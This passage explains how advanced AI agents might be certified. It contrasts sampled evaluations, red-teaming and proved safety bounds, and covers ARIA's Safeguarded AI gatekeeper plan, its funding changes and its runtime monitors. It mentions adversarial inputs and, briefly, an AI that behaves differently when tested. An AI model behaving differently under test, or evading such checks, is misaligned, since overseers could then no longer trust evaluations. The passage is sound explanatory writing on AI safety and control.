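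An AI agent that takes actions is harder to certify than a model that only writes replies, because its actions change what it sees next. The input distribution therefore depends partly on the agent, and a new version may face different inputs even if the outside world is the same. Some inputs may also come from people trying to make the agent fail, and a probability based on ordinary use means little for those inputs.

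### Sampled evaluations and proved bounds

The clearest plan for certifying advanced AI with a method like optimal uncertainty quantification comes from a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) contrasts three rules for deciding whether to release a system.

| Approach | Release the system if |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | At most p% of sampled answers to a finite set of questions are unsafe |
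| Red-teaming | Skilled people who try to provoke unsafe answers find none |
| Proved bound | For every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p% |

An evaluation can reveal a problem, but a good result provides little evidence about questions the evaluation didn't include. Users can also connect a model to other software, or to other copies of the same model, in more ways than anyone could test. The third rule is close to the condition for a safe verdict, U(A) ≤ ε, with the family of starting conditions as the information set A and p% as the tolerance ε.

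Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" to apply it. AI systems would help build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and human experts would check the model. Other AI systems would search for a proof that the probability of harm stays below the limit, and a small, trusted program would check each proof. The AI system that does the actual work would also be trained to be easier to verify. The limit would apply to events in the world, such as a power cut, because a rule about the AI's outputs alone cannot express most kinds of physical harm.

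The programme has since cancelled its machine-learning strand, which was meant to produce an AI controller with proved limits on its failure probability, tested in simulation. It moved the £18 million set aside for that strand to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, explains that the programme made these changes because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

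According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has budgeted a total of £59 million for the programme and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, such as energy grids, to concentrate on cybersecurity. A call for teams to build or attack verified security-critical systems was open until 1 July 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The main task is now to prove that software written by AI is correct, which avoids much of the difficulty with language models. If a trusted checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the program is reliable or behaves differently in tests. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to neural controllers and to models in which the probabilities are uncertain.

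The proof would cover only what is in the specification, under the assumptions in the model of the world. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to check the specification and the model most carefully. The plan also includes monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs and raise an alarm when they don't match.
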